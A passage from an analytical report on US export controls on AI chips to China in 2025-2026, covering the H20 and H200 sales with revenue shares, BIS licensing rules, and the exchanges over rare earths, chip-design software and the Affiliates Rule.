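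Most of the other rules survived. Sellers still needed a licence to send advanced chips to China in late 2026, and BIS had kept the foundry rule and narrowed the ways around it, according to Morrison Foerster. The trade truce of October 2025 left the controls on equipment, memory and US persons in place, and Washington is not known to have lifted them since. The main loosening was the case-by-case review of exports of the H200, which scores more than three times the 4,800 limit.

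## The H20 and the H200: selling weaker chips for a share of the revenue

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the H20 was just below the US performance limit for chips sold to China, and the H200 was far above it. That year the administration stopped sales of the H20 to China, promised three months later to allow them again, and then asked for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 there in return for 25% of the revenue. Chinese companies then bought few of either chip, largely because Beijing discouraged the purchases.

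### The H20 ban and its reversal

Nvidia sold the H20 in China without needing a licence until April 2025, when the US government began requiring one. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the speed of the H20's memory or of its connections to other chips, so Nvidia couldn't avoid it with a small design change.

Nvidia could hardly use its H20s, or the parts it had on order, outside China, where customers could buy better chips. It took a $4.5 billion charge as a result in the quarter that ended in April 2025, and recovered $180 million of it in the next (Nvidia, 2026). Chief financial officer Colette Kress reported a $4 billion fall in H20 revenue in Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), which covers May to July 2025 because Nvidia's financial years run ahead of the calendar. The company sold no H20s in China that quarter, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia delivers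 strong Q2, rides data center demand*.

Becher writes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the administration "quietly reversed its policy" in mid-July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave two explanations on the same day: Washington had made the H20 part of its deal with China over magnets, and selling the chip would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The two are hard to reconcile. If sales keep China dependent, they serve American interests, so allowing them is not a real concession and Beijing has no reason to give up anything in return.

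Both could be true if the two governments valued the chip differently. Beijing might have wanted computing power that year, while Washington was thinking about who would dominate the market in ten years. But Beijing then discouraged companies from buying the H20, which suggests it didn't value the chip much. In August 2025 Chinese negotiators reportedly asked Washington to ease its controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese firms need to make their own AI chips.

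The timing only loosely supports the idea that Washington allowed H20 sales in exchange for a Chinese concession, because it had already lifted its restrictions on chip-design software in return for the magnets. No official has named a concession that depended on the H20.

### Fifteen per cent of the revenue

In August 2025 Trump disclosed that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. He said he had asked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, for 20%, and Huang had bargained him down. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, accepted the same terms for a similar chip. Trump called the H20 obsolete and said he might also allow a weakened version of Blackwell.

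Officials had promised the licences about a month before the revenue-sharing deal, so the money can't explain the July reversal unless the two sides had already discussed it in private. The money wasn't a Chinese concession either, because Nvidia would pay it.

By late August the government had begun to issue licences, according to Fortune (2025). But Kress said officials had only "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15% of the revenue and had not published a regulation requiring it, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Nvidia left the H20 out of its forecast for the next quarter.

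Lawyers doubted that the government could legally charge for a licence at all. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids the government to charge a fee for submitting, processing or considering a licence application. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it rose with the value of the cargo, regardless of which port services the exporter used. A share of revenue also rises with the value of the goods.

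The government could answer that Nvidia agreed to pay, and that the charge applied to completed sales, not applications. But a company that can't sell without paying has not really volunteered. The courts may never settle the question, because the companies best placed to sue had little reason to; Nvidia, for one, preferred 85% of the revenue to none.

The sums were tiny. Nvidia sold about $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter when the ban began, most of it before the ban. In the three months to October 2025, with licences available, it sold about $50 million worth, and 15 per cent of that is $7.5 million.

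### How strong the H200 is

The H20 and the H200 belong to Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, but the H20 has only a fraction of the H200's computing power. When Trump approved the H200, Huawei's best AI chip was the Ascend 910C and Nvidia's was the B300. The figures below come from the manufacturers' specifications and published estimates for the Huawei chip.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | Memory, gigabytes | Memory speed, terabytes per second |
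|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 trillion | 96 | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 780 trillion | 128 | 3.2 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 trillion | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | up to 2,500 trillion | 288 | 8.0 |

The H200 can do 6.7 times as many calculations a second as the H20, but its memory is only 1.2 times as fast. Training a model mostly requires calculation, so the H200 is far better for that. But to answer a user's question, a chip has to read the model from memory again for each word or part of a word it produces. Reading 80 gigabytes takes an H20 20 milliseconds, an H200 about 17 and an Ascend 910C 25. When many users are served at once, the chip can do more calculation for each reading, so the H200's advantage grows.

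The H20 therefore mainly helped Chinese companies run models, while the H200 would also help them train new ones. Lutnick had said in July 2025 that Washington would sell Nvidia's fourth-best chip but withhold the top three, which included the H200.

On paper, the H200 is only about a quarter faster than Huawei's Ascend 910C at 16-bit calculation, although its memory is 50% faster. Supporters of the sale could argue that it gave China little that Huawei could not supply, but this comparison omits Nvidia's more mature software and the number of chips Huawei can make. Huawei also links 384 of its chips into one system to make up for their individual weakness, though this uses much more electricity. It designed its first Ascend 950 chip, due in early 2026, to perform about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, roughly half the H200's figure.

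### From announcement to sales

Trump announced the H200 decision on social media on 8 December 2025. He said approved customers in China could buy the chip, the United States would receive 25% of the revenue, and President Xi Jinping had responded positively when he told him. Blackwell and the generation after it, Rubin, remained off limits. According to ABC News, Trump had said he and Xi discussed Chinese purchases of American chips, though not Blackwell, at their October summit in South Korea. The two governments agreed to the trade truce there, so the H200 decision may have been a gesture to preserve it. Trump did not name anything China had given in return.

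The 25% had a different legal form from the earlier 15%. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explained that the government would route the chips through the United States and collect the money as a tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they would enter the country as imports before going on to China, and the Constitution allows import duties. In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% duty on a narrow group of advanced chips, exempting those for use in American data centres. A court could still decide that a duty on goods that enter the country only to leave again is a tax on exports.

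#### The January rule

The same month, BIS changed its licensing rule to review applications case by case for chips that scored under 21,000 on its performance measure and had a memory bandwidth under 6.5 terabytes a second. The H200 scores about 15,800, and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X, about 20,900. BIS set these limits to include chips that the president had already decided to let companies sell, whereas under Biden, Nvidia had designed chips to fit the existing limits.

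To qualify for this review, the seller had to show that exports would not cause shortages for American customers or take factory capacity from their orders. It could ship to China no more than half the volume of the product that it shipped for use in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the buyer had to have procedures to keep out prohibited users. Applications that did not meet the conditions still faced a presumption of denial. A BIS spokesperson described the conditions as "significant additional national security-related requirements" in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

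#### What BIS approved and what Nvidia sold

In November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the Export Control Reform Act to make the licensing record public. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to Chinese companies, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). That is about 26% of the chips they requested.

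ABC News reported that the approvals covered 21 applications and included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon has identified all four as having ties to the Chinese military. BIS granted the approvals between December 2025 and May 2026, and the records mark them "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). If those dates are right, BIS approved the first licences within weeks of Trump's announcement, possibly before it published the rule.

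Nvidia said the licences of May 2026 had not generated much interest, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress reported that licensed H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue from late April to late July. That revenue was $89 billion, so the sales came to less than $890 million. They rose to $2.4 billion in the next quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That was about 2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion.

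On 17 November 2026, Kress told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping the chips to China. BIS had filed its rule on remote access the day before. Huang had resigned the previous week over an affair with a former executive of a company under investigation for diverting chips, though the board reinstated him later that month. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia also left China out of its next forecast. That alone would mean little, since the August forecast had left China out too, and $2.4 billion of sales followed.

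Chinese companies appear to have bought only a small part of the approved quantity. At an assumed price of $27,000 each, the 879,000 approved chips would have been worth about $24 billion, and a 25% duty would have raised about $6 billion for the government. Nvidia's sales over the two quarters came to at most $3.3 billion, or 14% of the $24 billion, and the duty on them would have raised about $800 million. Nvidia's sales as a share of its own approvals are somewhat higher than 14%, because some of the approvals were for AMD's chips.

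### Why Beijing held its companies back

Chinese regulators began discouraging purchases within weeks of the H20 reversal. At the end of July 2025 the internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained "backdoors", hidden features that would let someone track the chip or shut it down remotely. Nvidia denied that it did. Regulators then asked large technology companies to justify buying H20s when Chinese chips were available, and discouraged their use in government work. Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" reportedly offended senior officials and made them push harder against purchases.

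In September 2025 China's internet regulator reportedly told the largest companies to stop ordering another chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and customs officers began inspecting shipments at major ports more strictly. Beijing also told state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips. In January 2026, as BIS was moving to allow exports of the H200, Chinese customs officials reportedly told import agents that the chip could not enter the country. Later that month Beijing reportedly allowed a few large companies to order several hundred thousand of them, subject to conditions.

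The security warnings were only partly a pretext. Members of Congress had proposed requiring chipmakers to add location tracking to advanced chips, and the Chinese regulator cited such proposals when it summoned Nvidia. An American industry group argued in September 2026 that one of the tracking bills would reinforce "the perception that U.S. products and services cannot be trusted", Roll Call reported. But if Beijing had thought the H200 was a serious security risk, it probably would not have let its largest technology companies order any.

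Commercial policy explains more of China's refusal to accept most H200 deliveries. After the refusals began, Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware.

Chinese companies have conflicting interests over Nvidia's chips. Alibaba, Tencent and other companies that train models compete with each other and with American developers, and could lose customers if they spend a year using weaker chips. Huawei and the other chipmakers want to sell to those same companies. A company that switches to Huawei has to rewrite software and put up with faults, and later users benefit when those faults are fixed. Each company therefore has a reason to buy from Nvidia and let others switch first.

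Beijing's import restrictions fit what Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's model predicts, with exceptions when its AI companies needed chips badly enough. The restrictions could also be a negotiating tactic, in which Beijing refused the H200 to show that it would not pay for older chips and was holding out for Blackwell or for memory. The evidence does not rule this out, but Beijing's rule for state-funded data centres would make little sense if it was only waiting for a better offer.

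### The argument for selling older chips

Huang and Lutnick both argue that sales keep Chinese developers tied to American technology. The tie is mostly software. Programmers write AI code for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a set of programming tools that runs only on those chips. As more people use CUDA, more ready-made code becomes available for it, and switching to other tools gets harder. If Chinese developers had to write for Huawei's chips instead, they would improve Huawei's tools. Chinese companies also let anyone download many of their models, so models tuned for Huawei's chips could help Huawei win customers in other countries.

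In April 2026 Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", Technopolis News reported. He was more cautious before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he argued that the world should build its AI on American technology and that America should get the most advanced chips first and in the largest numbers. He also said that until recently he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough. CBS News compared the two sets of statements in *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*.

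Lutnick's version adds that the chips sold to China should always be well below the best. This answers the objection that the sales would erase the American lead, as long as the gap stays wide and China can't close it by combining many weaker chips.

#### The critics' reply

Critics in both parties reject the bargain. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the banking committee, said the "door must be slammed shut" on advanced chips going to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). At the same hearing, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit and of lying to justify his sales to China. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, had said in September that Trump was the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls".

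According to Roll Call, the White House replied that the Biden administration had let critical technologies flow abroad. Nvidia did sell weakened chips in China the whole time Biden's rules were in force, but those chips were below the limit, and the H200 is far above it.

Nvidia says that the Chinese military has not bought its chips. Critics worry about more than direct purchases, because a company with military ties can buy chips for its cloud business and later use them for military work. The January rule's checks on users were meant to prevent this, but American officials have few ways to see what happens inside a Chinese data centre.

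The critics' economic objection is that Lutnick's argument depends on H200s replacing Huawei chips. If Chinese companies want more chips than Huawei can make, they will buy all of Huawei's output and H200s as well. The American chips then add to China's computing power without taking customers from Huawei.

### What a sale that mostly failed can show

Washington allowed the sales, and most of them didn't happen. The outcome weakens part of each side's case.

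Selling older chips can create dependence only if Chinese companies are free to buy them. Lutnick had announced on television that this dependence was the goal, and Beijing could block the plan with guidance, customs inspections and rules for state-funded projects, as it did for most of the period. Its resistance suggests that Huang and Lutnick were right that sales could create dependence, since Beijing would have had less reason to obstruct American sales if they posed no threat to Huawei's market.

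Chinese developers also stayed with Nvidia's technology when they could buy very little of it legally. In August 2026, after more than a year of small licensed sales, Kress listed DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and other leading Chinese models among those that run on Nvidia's chips. According to Technopolis News, every leading Chinese model showed signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, perhaps through data centres abroad. So Chinese developers kept depending on Nvidia without licensed sales while they had other ways to use its chips, but that dependence may not last if Washington closes those routes.

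Nvidia's 2026 results count against another argument for selling, that Chinese revenue pays for American research. The company's total revenue doubled in a year, and Kress expected supply to remain the bottleneck until at least early 2028. The H200 shipments to China also earned a lower profit margin than the rest of Nvidia's business. While Nvidia can sell everything it makes elsewhere, it loses little by giving up the Chinese market. That could change when supply catches up with demand.

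The critics feared a large transfer of computing power, and BIS did approve one, since 879,000 H200s could do about as many calculations as 5.9 million H20s. China received perhaps a seventh of that computing power, so the damage was smaller than the licences allowed. But the policy did not keep the damage small, because China could have had all 879,000 chips if Beijing had told its companies to buy them.

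It's also hard to know how much of the shortfall Beijing caused. ABC News quoted Nvidia as saying that the review and licensing process took more than half a year and that approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. The 25% charge made the chips more expensive, and companies with access to Blackwell chips abroad had less need for Hopper chips. Sales at least doubled between the second and third quarters, so demand may have been growing when Nvidia stopped shipping, and a longer trial might have had a different result.

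### "Only older"

Trump restated the policy on 20 November 2026, after a trip to Asia where he met Xi. "We want only older chips, and we don't mind if none go," he said (The News International, *Trump says only older US chips should go to China*, 2026). He added that China would make its own chips if the United States refused to sell them.

Those remarks are in tension. If selling chips to China holds back Chinese production, as the second remark implies, Trump should mind if none are sold. When a reporter asked whether he was considering easing the restrictions, he said the two governments were discussing "a very comprehensive deal". He gave no details, but his answer left open the possibility of including chips.

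Officials have not defined "older", and how strict the policy is depends on the definition. Three days later Trump said China might be able to buy Blackwell chips once they were outdated, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti's *Трамп допустил продажу Китаю чипов Blackwell производства Nvidia* (2026). When he approved the H200 in December 2025, it was one generation behind Nvidia's best. Nvidia began to ship Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin, in August 2026, so by the same standard Blackwell was already old enough to sell.

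A limit that moves like this brings back the "sliding scale" that Jake Sullivan rejected in 2022, because China could buy better chips each time Nvidia released a new generation. It is unclear how much one generation matters, but Nvidia advertises up to 30 times as much output per unit of electricity for Vera Rubin as for the best Blackwell system. If the real difference is anywhere near that, a one-generation delay is a considerable handicap in running models, and a limit based only on a chip's age gives little indication of how much computing power China would get.

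### Is selling for revenue a separate kind of policy?

The US government loosened part of its export controls for the H20 and the H200 and asked an American company for a share of the revenue. That looks like neither bargaining with China nor denying it chips.

The revenue share also fits poorly with the aim of keeping American chips in the Chinese market. Suppose Nvidia wants to keep $30,000 from each chip. If Washington takes 25% of the price, Nvidia has to charge $40,000, a third more. If Nvidia holds the price at $30,000, it keeps $22,500 and has less reason to sell. The lower margin on H200 shipments is consistent with Nvidia absorbing some of Washington's cut, although expensive memory may also explain it. A government that cared only about keeping China dependent on American chips would take no share of the revenue and might even subsidise the sales.

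The charge is hard to defend as a security measure. Economists often recommend taxing an activity that harms others, because the tax discourages the least valuable uses and compensates for some of the damage. A charge on chips could play the same role if each chip sold to China does a little harm to American security, but it would then be higher for riskier buyers. Washington set one rate for all of them, and Trump reached the first rate by haggling with Huang. The charge also doesn't make a chip less useful to the Chinese military, so a sale that is too dangerous without a charge is still too dangerous with a 25% charge.

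Taking a share of the revenue also gives the government a financial interest in approving licences. There is little sign that this interest influenced BIS, which approved about a quarter of the chips companies had asked to sell. Even the $6 billion those approvals might have raised is trivial beside a federal budget of about $7 trillion. The charge probably mattered more for defending the sales at home, since Trump could tell voters that taxpayers were getting something in return.

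Selling for revenue is therefore distinct in form, but on this evidence it was added to a commercial policy and was not the reason for it. It still affects the other two aims, security and bargaining. Officials who have allowed a chip's sale in return for a share of the revenue can't easily tell allies that it must not be sold for security reasons. They also can't offer Beijing access to that chip in exchange for a concession unless they first ban its sale again.

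### The six questions

The H20 decision is more likely to have been a bargaining tactic, because officials described it as one. The H200 decision looks more commercial, though Trump also used it to please Xi.

| Question | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| What was the stated aim? | In April 2025, to keep the chip out of a Chinese supercomputer; in July, a deal over magnets or Chinese dependence on American technology | To support American jobs and taxpayers while withholding Nvidia's best chips |
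| Did Washington offer or exchange it? | Officials said so after the reversal, but had denied it in June | Trump told Xi of the decision but is not known to have asked for anything |
| What did Washington receive? | A promised 15% of very small sales; no Chinese concession that anyone has tied to the chip | A 25% duty on at most about $3.3 billion of sales in the two quarters Nvidia reported; no known Chinese concession |
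| How long did it last? | The ban lasted about three months | BIS had left the licences in place in November 2026, when Nvidia stopped shipping |
| What election or domestic pressure was near? | No federal election for more than a year; Huang lobbied Trump in person | The 2026 midterms, Democratic criticism during Xi's September visit, and the inquiries into Nvidia |
| What did the target do? | Raised security concerns and told companies to avoid the chip | Blocked most deliveries, but let some large companies buy |

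## Controls exchanged for rare earths: design software and the Affiliates Rule

Lutnick said the H20 was part of the trade deal over magnets, but it is unclear whether China gave up anything extra for the chip. The exchange was clearer for two other American controls. In July 2025 Washington lifted a restriction on chip-design software after China agreed to approve exports of rare earths. That November Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule, and China suspended new mineral controls.

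### What China can withhold

Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which are used in powerful magnets for electric motors, wind turbines and missiles. China mined nearly 70% of the world's supply in 2024, according to a memo from the House Republican Policy Committee. It also refined about 91% and made about 94% of sintered magnets, the strongest kind. The refining share matters more than the mining share because a mine in another country offers little protection if its ore must be refined in China. China's share of gallium, a metal used in radar and power electronics, is about 98%.

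At first Beijing used this position narrowly. On 3 December 2024, a day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Since the ban covered only one destination, American buyers could still get some antimony through Thailand and Mexico.

On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country, China imposed a measure that was harder to avoid. It required export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them, whatever the destination. Chinese officials approved applications slowly, and the committee's memo calls the measure a "complete blockade", though in law it was a licensing system. The Asia Business Daily's *As China Blocks Rare Earth Exports, U.S. Signals Easing of Semiconductor Controls* reported factory shutdowns in the car and aviation industries.

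Licensing gives Chinese officials finer control over rare earth exports than a ban would, and it gives BIS the same control over chips. Chinese officials can approve shipments to Germany while delaying those to the United States, or release so little at a time that no buyer can build a stockpile. They can also speed up or slow down approvals without announcing it.

### Design software, May to July 2025

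At talks in Geneva in May 2025, the two governments cut the tariffs they had imposed that spring. Washington believed China had also promised to release the minerals, but China remained slow to approve exports. Beijing, in turn, objected that the day after the deal, BIS had warned companies that using Huawei's AI chips could break American export rules.

In late May BIS told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, the three main suppliers of chip-design software, that they needed licences to sell to China. Engineers use this software to lay out the billions of transistors on a chip and check the design before a factory makes it. The three companies had about three-quarters of the world market in 2021, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Chip Design Software Stocks Jump as Synopsys, Cadence Weigh Impact*. Synopsys had nearly $1 billion in sales in China in its 2024 financial year, about 16% of its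 total.

BIS sent each company a letter instead of publishing a rule. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) explained that such letters normally restrict sales to particular customers, but this time BIS treated the whole of China as a risk. Copies already installed in China kept working, but the suppliers could no longer provide updates or patches. The letters bound only their recipients, and BIS could withdraw them as easily as it had sent them. The law firm thought BIS might do so if relations improved.

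In the letters, BIS cited an unacceptable risk of military use. But it sent them during the dispute over magnets, while the Commerce Department was also restricting ethane, jet engine parts and nuclear materials. TTNews' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks* reported that in some cases the department did not tell other agencies that usually take part in such decisions, and judged that none of the measures seemed "intended to stick". On 11 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the United States was "strong enough to annoy you back equally".

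As the two sides met in London, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett had said that once they shook hands, Washington would ease its controls and China would release rare earths "in volume" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). China's commerce ministry did not confirm the details until 27 June, when it said that it would review and approve export applications and that the United States would cancel its restrictive measures, according to S&P Global's *China, US establish trade framework for 'controlled item' exports* (2025). Fortune reported that Lutnick insisted China move first. BIS withdrew the letters on 2 July, just under five weeks after Synopsys received its letter (Synopsys, 2025).

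Both governments eased restrictions they had only recently imposed. Washington fully restored sales of design software, while China sped up its rare earth approvals but kept the licensing system. The Wall Street Journal reported that China had limited the easing to six months, according to Wccftech. BIS could restrict sales again by sending new letters, but China could slow its approvals without any formal step.

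Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) concluded that the restriction had looked like a negotiating tactic, because keeping it would have done disproportionate damage. Geoffrey Gertz, a former National Security Council official quoted by TTNews, worried that Washington had "opened the door to negotiating away export controls" and that China would keep pushing. This concerned him more than whether the software mattered for security.

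### How the Affiliates Rule worked

Before September 2025, an Entity List restriction applied to the listed organisation and its branches, but not to legally separate subsidiaries (Gibson Dunn's *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls*). A listed company could therefore keep buying from American suppliers through a new subsidiary. Huawei had 131 unlisted subsidiaries in summer 2025, according to The Wire China.

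The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025. It automatically extended the restrictions on listed organisations to any company in which they held a combined stake of 50% or more, directly or indirectly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) based the threshold on the Treasury's long-standing practice for financial sanctions. The examples below use two invented listed companies, A and B.

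| Who owns the company | Share that counts | Restricted? |
|---|---|---|
| A owns 30%, B owns 25%, unlisted investors own the rest | 55% | Yes |
| A owns 49%, unlisted investors own the rest | 49% | No |
| A holding company owns 50%, and A owns 60% of the holding company | 50% | Yes |
| A holding company owns 50%, and A owns 40% of the holding company | 0% | No |

In the third case, A's indirect stake is 30% (60% of 50%). But A owns enough of the holding company to make it restricted too, so the holding company's whole 50% counts. In the fourth case, the holding company is not restricted, so its stake doesn't count.

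WireScreen, a data company, estimated that the rule extended the restrictions from roughly 1,300 listed parties linked to China to more than 20,000 subsidiaries. Kharon, which analyses sanctions risk, estimated that the number of restricted organisations worldwide rose from about 3,400 to tens of thousands, according to Geopolitechs' *The Strange Timing and Far-Reaching Impact of the “50% Trade Blacklist Expanding Rule”*. Both companies benefit when exporters worry about who owns their customers. Many of the subsidiaries may also never have bought anything American.

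In *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave a much smaller number, estimating that suspending the rule for a year would mean 245 fewer licence applications. That number doesn't measure the lost trade either. BIS generally presumes it will deny applications involving listed parties, so many exporters would have stopped selling without applying.

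### Why Beijing reacted strongly

The rule came two weeks after trade talks in Madrid. China's commerce ministry complained that Washington had kept adding restrictions since the talks and that this one affected thousands of Chinese companies. Officials previously had to name each company and find grounds for listing it, but the new rule could restrict companies that nobody in Washington had examined.

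The rule also went well beyond advanced chips. The Sun Malaysia reported that it might affect aircraft, medical equipment and factories making older chips, as well as hundreds of subsidiaries in places like the European Union and Britain. One such subsidiary was Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars, whose Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024. The day after the rule took effect, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, citing serious management failings. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers in several countries ran short of chips.

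On 9 October China announced its widest mineral controls yet. They added processing equipment, some battery and graphite materials, and five rare earths, bringing the total to 12 of the 17 rare earths (Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026)). The controls applied to products made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1% of their value. This provision resembled the American foreign direct product rule. China also adopted a 50% ownership test for subsidiaries of foreign companies on its own lists.

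Chinese officials had probably drafted most of the October controls before the Affiliates Rule came out, although the resemblance makes the controls look like a response to it. China announced them only ten days after the American rule, and eight of those days were a public holiday. The rule may have affected when Chinese officials used the controls and how they justified them more than what was in them.

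### The exchange at Busan

Trump responded by threatening an additional 100% tariff and export controls on "critical software". He and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed to a truce. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the terms.

- China would suspend the October controls for a year and issue general licences, which cover repeated shipments, for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users.
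- It would suspend its retaliatory tariffs, end its investigations of American chip companies and restrict exports of chemicals used to make fentanyl.
- It would buy 12 million tonnes of American soybeans by the end of 2025 and at least 25 million tonnes in each of the next three years.
- The United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule and its port fees on Chinese ships for a year from 10 November.
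- It would cut the tariffs it had imposed over fentanyl by 10 percentage points and keep other tariff increases suspended.

Washington also dropped its threat of a 100% tariff, the South China Morning Post reported. The agreement covered so many items that nobody can say exactly what China gave in return for the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, which had been in force for six weeks. But the rule was the only American export control in the agreement, and Bloomberg Government's *US Formally Delays Affiliates Rule for One Year in US-China Pact* (2025) called its suspension one of the administration's "key concessions".

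Whether China kept its side of the exchange is harder to assess. The White House said the general licences amounted to removing controls imposed since 2023. Yet in May 2026, after Trump visited Beijing, it announced in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) that China would address shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. Yttrium and scandium were among the seven metals China had put under licence in April 2025, and Global Rift noted that this licensing system was still in force in December 2026.

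### Two more months

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's suspension, the Affiliates Rule would return on 10 November 2026 unless officials acted. On 23 September, after meeting China's vice premier, He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would continue until 10 January 2027. ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) quotes him as saying they had discussed whether to do "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things". Bessent also said China was keeping its promise on soybeans but falling short on other farm products.

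The rule that put this into effect changed only the date. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it had not considered the public comments on the Affiliates Rule and would do so in later rules. More than a year after issuing the Affiliates Rule, officials had therefore neither defended it against its critics nor revised it.

China announced its own extensions on 9 November. It continued the pause on the October 2025 mineral controls until 10 January (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). It also extended the suspensions of a 24% tariff, port fees on American-linked ships, export controls on 16 American organisations and restrictions on 11 others (Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, 2026). Exporters still had to apply for licences to supply the 16 with goods that have military uses (Xinhua's *China extends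 suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026). Later in November China extended the suspension of its gallium, germanium and antimony restrictions to 27 January.

The extension took effect six days after the midterm elections, but the two governments had agreed to it in September, so the election results can't explain it. The original deadline may have suited Trump, because it let him go through the campaign without a new dispute over soybeans. A simpler explanation for the date is that it fell exactly a year after the previous tariff truce ran out.

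### What a dated suspension does

BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule until a set date instead of repealing it, so the rule returns if officials do nothing. Bringing back a repealed rule would have been a new hostile act, and Beijing could have blamed Washington for ending the truce. China's October controls work in much the same way. Each government knows when the other's controls are due to return, and both have to negotiate before then. This suits a relationship with little trust, because neither side has to give up its threat for good before the other does.

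But the rule still has effects while it is suspended. Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* advised companies to use the year to prepare for the rule's return. A Chinese company that expects to lose its American supplier on a known date has reason to stockpile and look for another supplier. It could also ask a listed owner to cut its stake from 51% to 49%, which would take the company outside the rule. So the longer the suspension lasts, the less the rule is likely to restrict when it comes back.

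China's threat also weakens with time. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, an American rare earth company, and guaranteed it a minimum price. But new refineries and magnet factories take years to build, so the two-month extension mainly gave both governments time for more talks.

### Who had the leverage

One reading is that Washington used its controls as leverage to regain access to minerals. The software episode fits this well. BIS restricted design software that Chinese designers needed, officials openly said what they wanted in return, and China approved more exports. But Washington was recovering access it had had until April, and it believed China had already promised in Geneva to restore that access.

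The other reading, that China forced Washington to give up a control it had meant to keep, fits the Affiliates Rule better. TTNews reported that officials had drafted a rule on subsidiaries by June 2025 and were already debating how to time it to avoid disrupting the talks. When BIS issued the rule, it gave no condition for lifting it and presented it as a way to close a loophole. An administration planning to trade the rule away might have done the same to increase its bargaining value, but there is no sign that anyone offered it to China before the October controls. BIS may also have wanted a lasting rule while the trade negotiators did not much care about it.

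Comparing conditions in March 2025, before the tariffs, with those after Busan shows that the overall result was more even than either reading implies.

| | March 2025 | After Busan |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese gallium, germanium and antimony for American buyers | Banned | China suspended the ban |
| The seven rare earths | No special licence needed | Licence needed, with general licences promised |
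| American chip-design software for China | Mostly unrestricted | Mostly unrestricted |
| Unlisted subsidiaries of listed companies | Mostly unrestricted | Mostly unrestricted, with the Affiliates Rule due to return |

Washington did better on gallium. China imposed its ban a day after the American rules on memory and equipment, then suspended it even though Washington kept those rules. China did better on rare earths, because it gained a licensing system it could tighten at any time. It also showed that it could get an American security rule suspended within weeks, which gives it a reason to try again.

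### The chip controls that stayed out

The exchanges did not include the main controls on AI chips. In London, officials excluded Nvidia's most advanced chips from the negotiations. Hassett also ruled out the H20, but the administration reversed that decision in July. The Busan terms do not mention the performance limits on chips, or the controls on high-bandwidth memory, chipmaking equipment and the work of US persons. They also left Huawei and the other Chinese companies on the Entity List. China had reportedly asked for relief from the memory controls in August, so the lack of such relief in the deal suggests that Washington refused.

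The published terms may not include everything Washington gave up. BIS reportedly held back some new controls during the 2025 talks, though the terms contain no promise to do so.

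## After the 2026 midterms: the remote access rule and the bills in Congress

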